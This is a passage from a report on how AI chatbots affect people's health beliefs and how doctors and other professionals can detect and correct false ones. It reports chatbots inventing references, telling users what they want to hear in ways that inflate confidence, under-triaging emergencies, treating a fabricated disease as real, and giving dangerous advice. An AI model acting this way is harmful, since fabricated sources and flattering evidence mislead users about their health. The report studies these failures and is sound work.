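Researchers have tested newer products mainly on written cases, without patients typing their own messages. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* evaluates the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 960 responses to variations of 60 cases. The service recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of the emergencies. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), it also recommended too much care in 64.8% of the cases that people could have managed at home. *CARE-Bench* also reproduces a May 2026 answer from ChatGPT-5.5 and finds that a lay reader would struggle to pick out what to do immediately. If so, the second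 kind of loss in the Oxford experiment may still occur with a current model.

Software can't reliably replace human participants in these studies. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. How well they did on a scenario was also unrelated to how well people did on it.

*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is a larger trial that randomly assigned people to use either DeepSeek or a search engine to diagnose common illnesses. According to its registration, it enrolled 6,360 participants and finished in July 2025, but its results do not seem to be out yet.

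### A single answer in place of a list

A page of search results usually contains several sources, and if they disagree, the reader can see that the question is open. A chatbot combines its material into one answer, so if that answer contains a mistake, the reader sees no other source beside it that contradicts it.

The Oxford conversations only partly fit this explanation, because participants often had more than one suggestion to compare and still chose badly. They may not have been able to tell a good answer from a poor one. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors and ten lay people rated the answers ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude gave to typical patient questions. The doctors saw clear differences between the models, while the lay people rated all three about equally well. The lay group was very small and mostly in their twenties, but seeing several answers side by side won't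 give much protection to readers who can't tell which is better.

How much harm single answers do also depends on how often they are wrong. *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026), an audit published in BMJ Open in April, asked five chatbots ten questions each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts judged 49.6% of the replies problematic, including 19.6% highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026).

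That figure is weak evidence about current chatbots. The researchers ran the tests in February 2025, and PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists the versions as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 (in Meta AI), Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, which came out in November 2022. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* explains that the researchers also worded their questions to push the models towards misinformation. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it will produce more bad answers than ordinary questions would. The audit also didn't test a search engine, which might have returned some very poor websites for the same questions.

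An audit of newer models found fewer problems. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* examined 44 answers about a wrist injury from ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Copilot and Perplexity. Eight answers, all from Copilot or Gemini, contained something inaccurate or misleading. The researchers considered none of the advice potentially harmful. The topic attracts less misinformation than vaccines do, so comparing the two audits can't show how much chatbots have improved.

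### Tailoring and follow-up questions

A search for "headache" returns much the same pages whether the person has a hangover or a bleed around the brain. A chatbot can tailor its answer to the person's age, medicines and how the pain began, which should make the answer more accurate if the user supplies the right details. Tailoring may also make a wrong answer more convincing, because the user has good reason to think it applies to them. None of the experiments here tests tailoring separately from a chatbot's other features, so the effect of tailoring on belief remains a reasonable guess.

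The evidence on follow-up questions is better. Breda and colleagues, who are mostly at Google, recruited 13,917 people through the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026 and randomly assigned them to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user guide the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, using either standard questions that doctors learn in training or questions the model chose.

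The researchers compared these lists with the diagnoses that some participants later reported receiving from a clinician. The four interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the version that let the user lead. The top five included a correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases with standard questions and 72.1% with the model's own questions, a difference that was not statistically significant.

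However, Breda and colleagues measured the chatbot's conclusions, not what the user believed afterwards. In the Oxford study, more than half of the loss happened after the chatbot had reached its conclusion. The version that let the user lead also ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, so this study doesn't test a 2026 model either.

A smaller trial did measure people's own decisions. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues had lay people decide how urgently to seek care, first unaided and then with help. Those who used a good symptom checker, an app made for assessing symptoms, improved from 53.2% to 64.5% correct. Those who used a language model barely changed, going from 54.8% to 54.2%. A symptom checker typically asks its questions in a set order and ends with one clear recommendation, and either could explain the improvement.

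### Agreement with the user

Search engines can also confirm what people already think. Someone who suspects that coffee is bad for them may type "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine health effects" and then read only about risks. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* cites research showing that people don't recognise such queries as biased. But a search engine can only return existing pages, whereas a chatbot can write new support for almost any idea.

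The paper argues that this can mislead even a perfectly rational person. Suppose a man has to guess the rule behind a set of three numbers. He thinks "increasing by two" and "all even" are equally likely, and he knows that if the rule were "all even", only one random example in ten would increase by two. If he takes the examples to be random, seeing 8-10-12 should raise his confidence in "increasing by two" from 50% to 91%, and a second example like it should raise it to 99%. But if a chatbot chose both examples because they matched his guess, he would have seen them under either rule, so he has become almost certain without learning anything about which rule is right.

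The researchers tested this on 557 people with GPT-5.1. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and rated their confidence, then received new examples over two more rounds. The true rule was that all three numbers were even. Of those who used the default chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who received random examples that fitted the rule. The default chatbot also inflated confidence about as much as one the researchers had told to be sycophantic.

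More people dropped out of the random group, but even if every dropout is counted as a failure, about a quarter of the group found the rule. Flattery doesn't seem to explain the result, because people whose chatbot was told to praise them did no worse than those with the default one (11.8% found the rule). The choice of examples probably held people back.

In most real conversations, a chatbot also supplies facts and objections. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with someone else. After saying which way they were leaning, participants talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic, or decided without any chat. The ordinary chatbot raised 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, it brought people with opposite leanings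 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the effect, and 82.3% expected the chatbot to push these people further apart.

The more sycophantic version of the chatbot brought people's opinions together less, but it did not push them further apart than having no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann think that users allow for some flattery and still learn from the content. Opinions moved closer together when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments and stated more facts. Participants also became more confident, and they became more accurate on questions with a right answer. So a professional can't conclude that a chatbot misled a client just because the client has become more confident.

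Quarrels may be a harder case, because the chatbot has only one side of the story and few facts to correct the user with. In the quarrel experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more in the right, trusted the chatbot more, and were more willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann found that extra sycophancy made a chatbot seem less useful, but their ordinary chatbot was already agreeable, so people may like agreement only up to a point.

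These experiments show that agreement can affect what people believe. But none of them had a group that used a search engine, so they can't show that a client who asked a chatbot ends up with more one-sided beliefs than a client who typed a leading query into Google.

### Sources out of sight

A search result usually shows the website's name before the reader opens it. Someone who knows and trusts the NHS can go directly to its website, as many of the Oxford control group did. A chatbot's answer may draw on the same page without naming it, so the user has to judge the answer by how it reads.

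Newer chatbots still invent some of the sources they list. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* checked the references that three chatbots gave in answers about a skin condition. ChatGPT-5.2 always supplied references, but between 18.2% and 50.0% of them were invented. For DeepSeek-V3.2, between 10.0% and 58.3% were invented. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific reference for 70% of the questions. An answer with invented references can look better supported than an answer with none, even though the second is more honest.

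People might not use the sources even if they saw them. One of the three chatbots in the Oxford experiment, Command R+, searched the internet before it replied, and its users did no better than users of the other two. A proper test would give people the same answer with and without its sources and then measure what they believe.

### People who felt calmer after asking a chatbot

Some users say chatbots frighten them less than search engines do. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ding and Wang, 2026) reports interviews with 48 Chinese adults who had asked a chatbot about symptoms. Several described ordinary searches as fragmentary and alarming. One said of the chatbot, "It didn't exaggerate the risks, and I stopped imagining the worst."

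A chatbot could also have the opposite effect. People who usually put off seeing a doctor said that a chatbot had persuaded them to go. One interviewee had expected a problem to go away until the chatbot advised treatment at a major hospital. Ding and Wang call this "calibrated" appraisal, meaning that people's worry comes to match how serious the problem is.

This is plausible. A chatbot can explain that most headaches are harmless, while the search results that White and Horvitz studied gave brain tumours far too much prominence. But Ding and Wang measured calibration by asking people whether AI had helped them judge their symptoms reasonably and stay calm, and did not check whether the symptoms deserved more worry. The Oxford participant whom GPT-4o told to lie down in a dark room might have given the chatbot a high score, even though the scenario described a medical emergency.

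Ding and Wang also surveyed 546 people who had used AI for a health problem and seen a doctor within the previous six months. Those who thought more highly of the AI's answers reported more calibrated appraisals (a correlation of 0.55) and more trust in doctors (0.49). Everyone surveyed had used AI, so the survey can't show whether people who only searched would have felt worse. People with a generally positive outlook may also rate the AI, their own judgement and their doctor highly. On a scale of 1 to 5, respondents rated their trust in chatbots at 3.66, above search engines (3.26) and below doctors (3.82).

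The interviews suggest why patients might continue to trust doctors. One person with stomach pain feared a virus that was in the news, but the AI and the doctor both attributed the pain to recent meals, which made the doctor's diagnosis easier to accept. Disagreement could reduce trust. Another interviewee had a radiating pain that the AI suggested might be shingles. The first doctor saw no rash and ordered a breast examination, which found nothing. A second doctor confirmed that shingles could cause such pain. The patient lost trust in the first doctor but continued to seek medical care.

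### What is new and what carries over

The Oxford experiment shows that people could do worse with a chatbot than with the sources they already used, at least with the models of 2024. Breda and colleagues show that a chatbot reaches better conclusions when it interviews the user. The sycophancy experiments show that a chatbot's choice of evidence can make people surer without making them more accurate, but it is still unknown whether this happens more with chatbots than with search engines. Single answers, tailoring and hidden sources could plausibly affect beliefs too, but no experiment here has isolated the effect of any of them.

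Several findings from the search era still seem to apply. In Levine and Mehrotra's experiment, searching the internet barely changed how well people judged the urgency of a problem, and in the trial by Kopka and colleagues, using a language model made no difference. Many of Ding and Wang's interviewees hid their AI use because they feared that the doctor would feel mistrusted, much as patients who had searched the internet did. Those who mentioned it mostly described helpful responses.

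Experiments that measured people's anxiety before and after they searched online found that the average hardly changed. This finding is less certain to apply to chatbots, because there are no comparable experiments on them here. Even if average anxiety hardly changed, a chatbot could badly harm a few people, including those with delusions or a compulsion to check.

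## How can a professional tell where a belief came from and whether it is wrong?

Professionals can often find out where a belief came from by asking, though many clients who used a chatbot are reluctant to say so. Guessing from how a client talks is much less reliable. Even when professionals know the source, they have to check separately whether the belief is wrong, for instance by doing an examination or reading a contract, and they sometimes find that the chatbot was right.

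### Who keeps quiet about a chatbot

*Generative AI use before medical visits* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026) surveyed 1,044 Polish adults, recruited mainly through Instagram. Of the 519 who had used AI before a medical visit, 82.5% said they had not told the doctor, and 11.9% said they had.

The survey didn't establish whether the visit took place, so the result doesn't mean that four in five patients hide their chatbot use from the doctor. Some may have had no doctor to tell, since 144 of the 519 said they had at some point given up a visit because AI suggested they didn't need one. But people who had never given up a visit for this reason answered "No" about as often (82.7%), so skipped visits probably don't explain most of the result.

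Among those who answered "No", 87.9% had feared a negative reaction, 72.7% hadn't wanted to undermine the doctor's authority, 30.4% said the doctor hadn't asked, and 29.2% hadn't thought it important. Respondents could tick several reasons from a fixed list, which may have inflated the figures, but many more chose fear than forgetfulness.

Patients give different reasons for not mentioning complementary medicine. *Exploring the Landscape of Complementary and Alternative Medicine (CAM)* covers 92 people with multiple sclerosis in Riyadh who used such treatments. Among those who hadn't always told their doctor, about half thought it wasn't important, a third said the doctor hadn't asked, and only one in eight feared criticism. A simple question should be enough for patients who give the first two reasons, but with those who are afraid, the doctor also has to show that an honest answer won't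 cause trouble.

The booking company Zocdoc commissioned a survey of 1,000 American patients and 1,000 healthcare providers. Its report, *The Health Secret 1 in 5 Patients Keep From Their Doctors*, found that more than one in five patients had hidden AI use from their doctor, and nearly a quarter hadn't but said they would. Among Generation Z adults, 77% had hidden it or said they would. Patients worried that the doctor would judge them (39%), disapprove (38%) or dismiss them (31%).

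Zocdoc doesn't make clear whether the one in five is a share of all patients or only of those who use AI. A little over a quarter of the patients had asked AI a health question, so if the figure covers all patients, most AI users must have hidden their use at least once, which would be close to the Polish result. If it covers only AI users, about four in five had never hidden their use.

Zocdoc considers the fear largely unfounded, because 77% of the providers felt positively about patients using AI for medical questions and nearly four in five wanted to be told. But providers may sound more welcoming in a survey than in a busy clinic. *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of health consumers in Saudi Arabia, found that 66.3% of 383 people had not told their doctor or another professional. Of the third who had, about half got no comment,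 28% were warned against using AI, and 19% were encouraged. Patients who expect a warning, even a friendly one, may prefer to say nothing.

Therapists who see young people should also expect most of them not to mention using a chatbot. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. About a fifth had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Of these, 63.3% had told nobody, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. Chatbot use was more common (27.7%) among those who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health, but these users were no more likely than the others to have told anyone.

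Some people turn to a chatbot because they don't want to discuss the problem with a person. In a Pew Research Center poll, 18% of American adults said they use chatbots to get health information they are uncomfortable talking about. Asking these people about their chatbot use also means asking about the problem that embarrasses them.

### Asking directly

Asking patients whether they used AI before a visit takes a few seconds, and 71.8% of all respondents in the Polish survey thought doctors should do it. Wójcik and colleagues suggest testing whether a routine question, worded so that chatbot use sounds normal, would get more patients to disclose it. Until that is tested, advice on how to word the question is based on experience.

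Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor in Boston, told Zocdoc that patients often credit another source for what they learned from AI, probably because they worry that he will be offended. He tells them that many doctors use AI too and that he would rather know how it shaped their thinking. Chinese patients told Ding and Wang that they, too, presented a chatbot's ideas as something else, either their own thoughts or tentative questions.

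"Where did you read that?" may get a vague answer, and it can sound like a challenge. "Did you use ChatGPT?" misses people who got the idea elsewhere, such as the library patrons who asked for nonexistent books they had seen in a newspaper. It may also miss people who read an AI summary above their search results and think of that as searching. A doctor could instead say, "Many people look things up or ask a chatbot before they come in. Did you, and what did you find?"

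A professional shouldn't assume that a false belief came from a chatbot. According to TechTarget's *Docs say medical misinformation is on the rise* (2026), doctors see social media, rather than patients' chatbot use, as the biggest contributor to the rise in medical misinformation.

### Guessing from how the client talks

A client who uses unusual technical vocabulary, or who arrives with a tidy list of possibilities and a plan, may have consulted a chatbot. These signs are weaker evidence the more common they are among people who haven't used one.

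Suppose 30% of a doctor's patients used a chatbot before the visit, and 40% of them use unusual technical terms, compared with 15% of the other patients. Out of 1,000 patients, 120 of the 300 chatbot users and 105 of the 700 others would use such terms. Of those 225 patients, 53% used a chatbot, so a doctor who assumes that each of them did will be wrong almost half the time.

The 40% and 15% are made up for illustration. The 30% is close to the 32% of American adults who told KFF that they had sought health advice from AI in the past year, but fewer will have asked about the problem that brings them to a particular appointment. The result also changes a lot with the share of patients who use chatbots:

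| Share of patients who used a chatbot | Chance that a patient with the sign used one | Chance that a patient without the sign used one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 7% |
| 30% | 53% | 23% |
| 60% | 80% | 51% |

A doctor with mostly elderly patients should therefore treat technical vocabulary as much weaker evidence of chatbot use than a doctor at a university clinic would. Patients may also have learned the terms by working as nurses or living with the illness for twenty years, and they won't like being told they sound like ChatGPT.

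Several signs together are stronger evidence than one, but by less than it seems. If a tidy list were as informative as the vocabulary and the two signs were unrelated, there would be a 75% chance that a patient who showed both had used a chatbot. But people who prepare carefully probably tend to show both, whether or not they used a chatbot, so the real figure would be lower. The signs are a good reason to ask the patient about chatbot use, but they aren't reliable enough to replace asking.

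### Errors that reveal their source

Some errors are far better evidence of where a belief came from than vocabulary is. If a mistake comes from only one place, anyone who repeats it must have got it from there, directly or through someone else.

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes an eye condition that Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up in early 2024. They called it bixonimania and claimed it was linked to computer screens. They described it in two blog posts and two papers on a preprint server, a website for research that other scientists have not yet reviewed. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper included a statement that it was entirely made up.

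By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some of these answers were to questions about discoloured eyelids that didn't mention bixonimania.

At that time, a patient who complained of bixonimania would almost certainly have got the word from a chatbot, because no textbook contained it and no doctor used it. Suppose that one in 1,000 chatbot users mentioned it, compared with one in 100,000 other people, who might have seen the blog posts. If 30% of patients used chatbots, 98% of those who mentioned the disease would be chatbot users. A tracer can be informative even if few users repeat it, as long as hardly anyone else does. But a patient who doesn't mention bixonimania may well have used a chatbot, because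 very few users would mention it.

Tracers also stop working once people can learn about them from other sources. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India cited the invented papers in a journal article, so people could read about the disease in a real publication until the journal retracted the article. *Nature* exposed the hoax on 7 April 2026, and Kumar (2026) writes in *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot* that many chatbots then began to answer that the disease was fictional. A patient who mentions it now is more likely to have read about the hoax than to have heard from a chatbot that the disease is real.

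The invented references that librarians look up also become weaker evidence that a belief came from a chatbot as they spread into published bibliographies. A rule from the wrong country's tax law has always been weak evidence, because a British client can find American rules on an ordinary website.

### Reading the conversation together

If the client still has the conversation, the professional can ask to look at it with them. Jordan Dale, a Houston hospital doctor and his hospital's chief health AI officer, prefers this to hearing only the chatbot's conclusion. *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health* (Benton, 2026) reports that when patients mentioned a different diagnosis from AI, Dale looked at the questions they had typed. He noticed that these were missing details such as their full list of medications and whether the pain went away with a particular movement.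 He thinks AI often gets only the part of the story that was easy to type.

The doctor can also read the conversation to see what the chatbot contributed. If the patient's first message was "I think I have lupus, does a rash fit?", the patient brought the idea and the chatbot may have made them surer of it. If the patient listed only symptoms, the chatbot probably introduced lupus. The doctor can see whether the chatbot offered lupus as the answer or as one of several possibilities. Patients may not remember this accurately, and in the Oxford experiment people often ended up with a different answer from the one the chatbot suggested.

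It's worth checking which documents the chatbot had, because an answer based on the laboratory report deserves more attention than one based on the patient's memory of it. KFF found that 41% of people who use AI for health information had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes.

Reading the conversation takes longer than asking a question, and a doctor with 50 patients in a morning can't read a 30-turn conversation. The opening message and the final answer may be enough. The client may show only one of several conversations. Some clients won't want to show any, since people confide intimate thoughts and past trauma to chatbots they perceive as free of judgement, according to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use them. A therapist can ask for only the part that matters, and a lawyer should think about confidentiality before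 asking for a copy. The evidence for this method comes only from doctors like Dale who find it useful, not from any trial.

### Checking the belief itself

The professional first needs to know exactly what the client believes, wherever the belief came from. A patient who says "ChatGPT says it's my thyroid" may mean that a thyroid problem is possible or that it is certain, or may be asking for a particular blood test. The doctor can restate the claim in plain words and ask whether that is what the patient means. This often turns a vague conviction into a claim that a test can confirm or rule out.

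The next step is to find out what the client told the chatbot and what they left out. A missing fact matters only if it would change the answer, and working this out can also help the client. Cornelius James, a doctor at the University of Michigan, told Zocdoc that the prompt can become a chance to explain how one detail, such as a medication or a risk factor, could change the output.

Typing the missing detail into the same chat is a weak way to test this. The model may change its answer because the detail matters, or because the user now seems to expect a different one. Dale told Benton that doctors are also usually reluctant to take a patient's records and consult AI together in the office, because HIPAA, the American health privacy law, doesn't cover consumer apps such as ChatGPT Health.

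The professional should then check the claim against evidence that doesn't depend on the chatbot's opinion or their own. A doctor may examine the patient or order a scan. A lawyer can read the contract and the emails about the late delivery, and an accountant can look at the sales records instead of the bank balance. A teacher can ask the student to solve a new problem without help.

A professional needs a check whose result would differ depending on who is right. The chest X-ray that the mother in Zhejiang refused would have been a good check, because pneumonia and asthma can both cause a cough, but the X-ray could have shown pneumonia. In the shingles case that Ding and Wang describe, the first doctor looked for a rash and saw none, but this couldn't rule out shingles because the pain can start before the rash appears.

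After the check, the professional still has to decide what to say if the belief is wrong, or change their own view if it is right.

### When the chatbot is right

The second doctor's opinion in the shingles case supports the chatbot's suggestion but doesn't prove it, because Ding and Wang don't report a test that confirmed shingles. They also relied on the patient's account, and the first doctor might have had good reasons to order a breast examination.

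Another interviewee had a flare-up of gum disease late at night. A chatbot mentioned irrigation (rinsing out the infected area) as a possible alternative to medication or extraction. The next day the dentist recommended extraction. The patient was afraid of it and asked to try irrigation first, and the dentist agreed. The dentist's original advice may have been sound, but it didn't take the patient's fear into account, and the patient knew to ask about irrigation only because the chatbot had mentioned it.

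A chatbot can also be right before any professional is involved. Michigan Public's *ChatGPT saved my life* (2026) describes how Bethany Crystal woke from a nap with red spots on her legs, and ChatGPT told her she needed immediate evaluation for a possible bleeding risk. Doctors eventually diagnosed immune thrombocytopenic purpura, an autoimmune disorder that can leave the blood with too few platelets to clot properly. Crystal says she might not have reached the emergency room in time if ChatGPT hadn't been so insistent.

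The same report includes a patient whom AI advised to try ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, for testicular cancer. It also includes a man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting down on salt, took sodium bromide, and then had hallucinations. Crystal and the cancer patient could have sounded equally sure at a reception desk. Stories like these show that chatbots can be right or dangerously wrong, but not how often, because people retell the dramatic ones.

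Studies of diagnosis give a better idea of how accurate AI is. Parsons's *Dr. ChatGPT is getting good at diagnosing* cites an April 2026 study in which OpenAI's o1 model correctly diagnosed 78% of complex cases. OpenAI released that model in 2024, and current ones are stronger. Michigan Public also describes a comparison in which a leading human diagnostician, of a kind few patients see, did only slightly better than AI.

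A model that does well on written cases may do much worse with what a patient types, as in the Oxford experiment, so these figures don't mean that a patient's chatbot diagnosis has a 78% chance of being right. The doctor can also examine the patient and see whether they are frightened.

A doctor who is right more often than the chatbot should still take disagreements with it seriously. Suppose the doctor is right in 80% of cases and the chatbot in 70%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, only the doctor is right in 240 and only the chatbot in 140, so when exactly one of them is right, it is the chatbot 37% of the time. In reality, the same cases are often hard for both. If both were wrong in 150 cases instead of 60, that figure would fall to 25%, which is still too high to ignore when the illness is serious and the test is cheap.

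### How anchoring misleads both sides

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to a first idea and adjust too little afterwards. A patient who has read in a chatbot's answer that they have an ulcer may describe the burning in their stomach and leave out that they get breathless on the stairs. A doctor who hears "ulcer" in the first minute may ask mostly about food and stomach pain. If the doctor also settles on an ulcer, that diagnosis partly repeats the chatbot's, even though the two seem independent.

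Doctors can also anchor on their own first impression. In a 2024 trial covered by Slashdot's *ChatGPT-4 Beat Doctors at Diagnosing Illness, Study Finds*, access to a chatbot did not improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning overall, although the chatbot alone did better than the doctors. The doctors may have clung to their first diagnosis, or they may not have known how to get a good answer from the chatbot. Doctors have had more practice with chatbots since then.

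Patients may anchor on the doctor too. Wójcik and colleagues asked all 1,044 respondents whom they would trust more if a doctor's diagnosis contradicted an earlier suggestion from AI. Ninety-four percent chose the doctor, 6% were undecided, and nobody chose the AI. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, patients said they checked the chatbot's answers against what their doctors said, and trusted the chatbot less when the two conflicted.

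This usually protects patients, but it also means that someone with a correct belief may drop it as soon as the doctor disagrees. Not everyone does. About half of the Polish respondents who had used AI for health said they had afterwards questioned a doctor's diagnosis or recommendations. But if patients don't say where their question came from, the doctor can't examine the reasoning behind it.

Doctors can reduce the risk by taking the history and noting their own list of possible explanations before they ask what the chatbot suggested. They can still ask early on whether the patient used one. They should then have a specific reason for rejecting any explanation that appears only on the chatbot's list, or a plan for checking it later. In the shingles case, the first doctor could have ordered the breast examination and also told the patient to come back at once if a rash appeared.

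## Which ways of correcting a belief work?

Corrections usually work, at least for a while. They seem to work best when the professional finds out why the client believes the claim, explains what is wrong with it and offers another explanation in its place. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on beliefs about vaccines, conspiracy theories and fictional news stories. Only two of the studies below tested corrections of beliefs that a chatbot had created, and both measured the result within the same session.

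### The warehouse fire

The continued influence effect is the tendency of misinformation to keep shaping a person's reasoning after they have accepted its correction. In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, Johnson and Seifert describe how information people have already worked into their memory of an event can influence their judgement even after newer information discredits it. Johnson and Seifert's best-known experiment uses a story about a warehouse fire. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018) repeated it online with the same story in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*.

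The 78 participants read 15 short messages about the fire. The sixth implied that carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders had played a role. One group read nothing to contradict this. Another group learned from the thirteenth message that the warehouse had contained no paint or gas cylinders. A third group read the same correction and then a message suggesting arson. Everyone then answered questions such as why the fire had spread so quickly, and the researchers counted how often participants blamed the paint or gas.

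In experiments like this, people still blame the paint and gas even when they remember the correction. According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, they do so less than people who read no correction, but often more than people who never read the claim.

The usual explanation is that a plain correction rules out paint as the cause of the fire without giving readers another cause, so the paint comes back to mind. Arson gives them another cause. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in support of supplying an alternative. In the online rerun, however, both corrections led to fewer answers that blamed paint or gas, and the group that read about arson did not do clearly better than the group with the plain correction. These groups had only 25 and 21 people, so the experiment could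 easily have missed a difference.

A patient who hears only "it isn't your thyroid" still feels tired and has no other explanation for it. The doctor in Beijing who ruled out a muscle strain could give another explanation for the pain, because the examination had found a joint problem. A doctor who has no diagnosis yet can at least say what else might explain the symptoms and which test would show it. This seems sensible, but the fire experiments don't test it.

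### Do corrections backfire?

Some professionals may hesitate to correct a client because they have heard that corrections strengthen false beliefs. One version of this idea is that repeating a myth makes it more familiar, and people mistake familiarity for truth. According to *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, the only clear demonstration was an unpublished study of a flyer that listed myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Half an hour after reading the flyer, people misremembered many of the myths as facts.

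Later researchers have mostly failed to find this backfire effect. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* reran a vaccine study that had reported it, testing people immediately and a week later, and did not reproduce it. Connor Desai and Reimers even cite evidence that corrections work better when they repeat the false claim, presumably because people can then see what the correction is about.

Another version is that people hold a false belief more strongly after a correction that threatens their politics or values. Nyhan and Reifler found this in 2005 among American conservatives who read a correction about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, but not when they tried again in 2006. *Processing political misinformation*, which recounts this history, found no such backfire in its own two experiments. Wood and Porter tested thousands of people on dozens of divisive issues and found that backfires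 were rare, as *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) notes.

Corrections may backfire when people distrust them. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* used stories in which readers had reason to doubt the correction, such as a denial by a city spokesperson. It found a backfire effect in people's written answers but not in their ratings. A client who suspects that a lawyer is defending a fee, or that a doctor is defending an earlier mistake, might react the same way. Professionals therefore have good reason to show their evidence, but little reason to avoid correcting people.

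### Refuting a claim in detail

A detailed refutation names a claim and explains why it is wrong. *Effects of debunking interventions on endorsement of alternative medicine* tested such refutations in Peru on the egg cleanse, a folk remedy in which a healer passes an egg over the patient's body. Some participants read a refutation tailored to their own reasons for using the remedy, and others read a general one.

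Both kinds made people less likely to endorse those reasons. But it was harder to change whether people thought the egg cleanse worked, would use it, or preferred it to conventional medicine. The paper cites a similar result for vaccines, where a message reduced belief in misinformation but not reluctance to get vaccinated. *Assessing the role of conspiracy beliefs in oncological treatment decisions* warns that messages against cancer misinformation may not work and recommends testing them first.

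A client can concede every point and still go ahead with the original plan. An accountant who has explained why an expense isn't deductible should also ask what the client now intends to put on the tax return.

### The empathetic refutational interview

Psychologists developed the empathetic refutational interview for people who are hesitant about vaccines. It has four steps:

1. The doctor asks open questions to find out what worries the patient and why.
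2. The doctor affirms whatever is reasonable in the worry, without endorsing the false claim.
3. The doctor explains why the claim is wrong and gives another explanation, in a way that respects the underlying motive.
4. The doctor gives the facts about the vaccine.

Romania's first campaign for the HPV vaccine, which protects against a virus that can cause cervical cancer, failed partly because people feared it was a drug experiment. A doctor could tell a worried parent that it is right to ask how a medicine was tested, and explain that the trials took place before the vaccine's approval. That explanation wouldn't address another parent's religious objection to the vaccine.

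In *A field test of empathetic refutational and motivational interviewing*, Fasce, Mustață and colleagues (2025) tried the method with 30 Romanian general practitioners and 334 hesitant patients. Some doctors learned the method, some learned motivational interviewing, and the rest had no training. In motivational interviewing, the doctor draws out the patient's own reasons for changing and offers information with the patient's permission, but doesn't refute anything.

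| Willingness to be vaccinated | No training | Empathetic refutational | Motivational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 5.39 | 4.20 | 5.00 |
| Average rise | 0.43 | 1.79 | 1.26 |
| Afterwards, adjusted for the starting level | 5.46 | 6.24 | 6.06 |

The average increases exaggerate the benefit, because patients in the refutational group started less willing and so had more room to improve. After the researchers adjusted for this and for differences between doctors, those patients were still about half a standard deviation more willing than the patients of untrained doctors. The difference for motivational interviewing was slightly too small to be statistically significant. Neither method had a significant effect on general attitudes to vaccines after adjustment.

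The results for behaviour favoured motivational interviewing instead. Patients whose doctors used it were 34 percentage points more likely to book a vaccination than those in the untrained group. The refutational interview was associated with a 28-point increase over the untrained group, which was not statistically significant. The trial included too few doctors to show which method is better. The researchers also counted bookings rather than vaccinations, and one doctor in the refutational group admitted choosing patients who would have "something to discuss".

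Patients were about equally satisfied in all three groups, so refuting their beliefs didn't seem to offend them. The doctors found it easier to answer arguments against vaccines after the refutational training, but motivational interviewing made no significant difference. *Piloting short empathetic refutational interview modules in clinical training* reports a British pilot of shorter versions of the training. These may suit clinics that can't spare staff for a long course.

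### Refutation texts for students

Teachers can use a refutation text, which states a common misconception, says it is wrong and explains the correct idea. An ordinary textbook passage gives only the correct idea, so a student may read it without noticing that it conflicts with what they believe. *The inhibitory impact of collaboration on the continued influence effect of misinformation* describes a theory that an error stays in memory and comes back automatically. To connect the error with the correction, a student needs to have both in mind at once.

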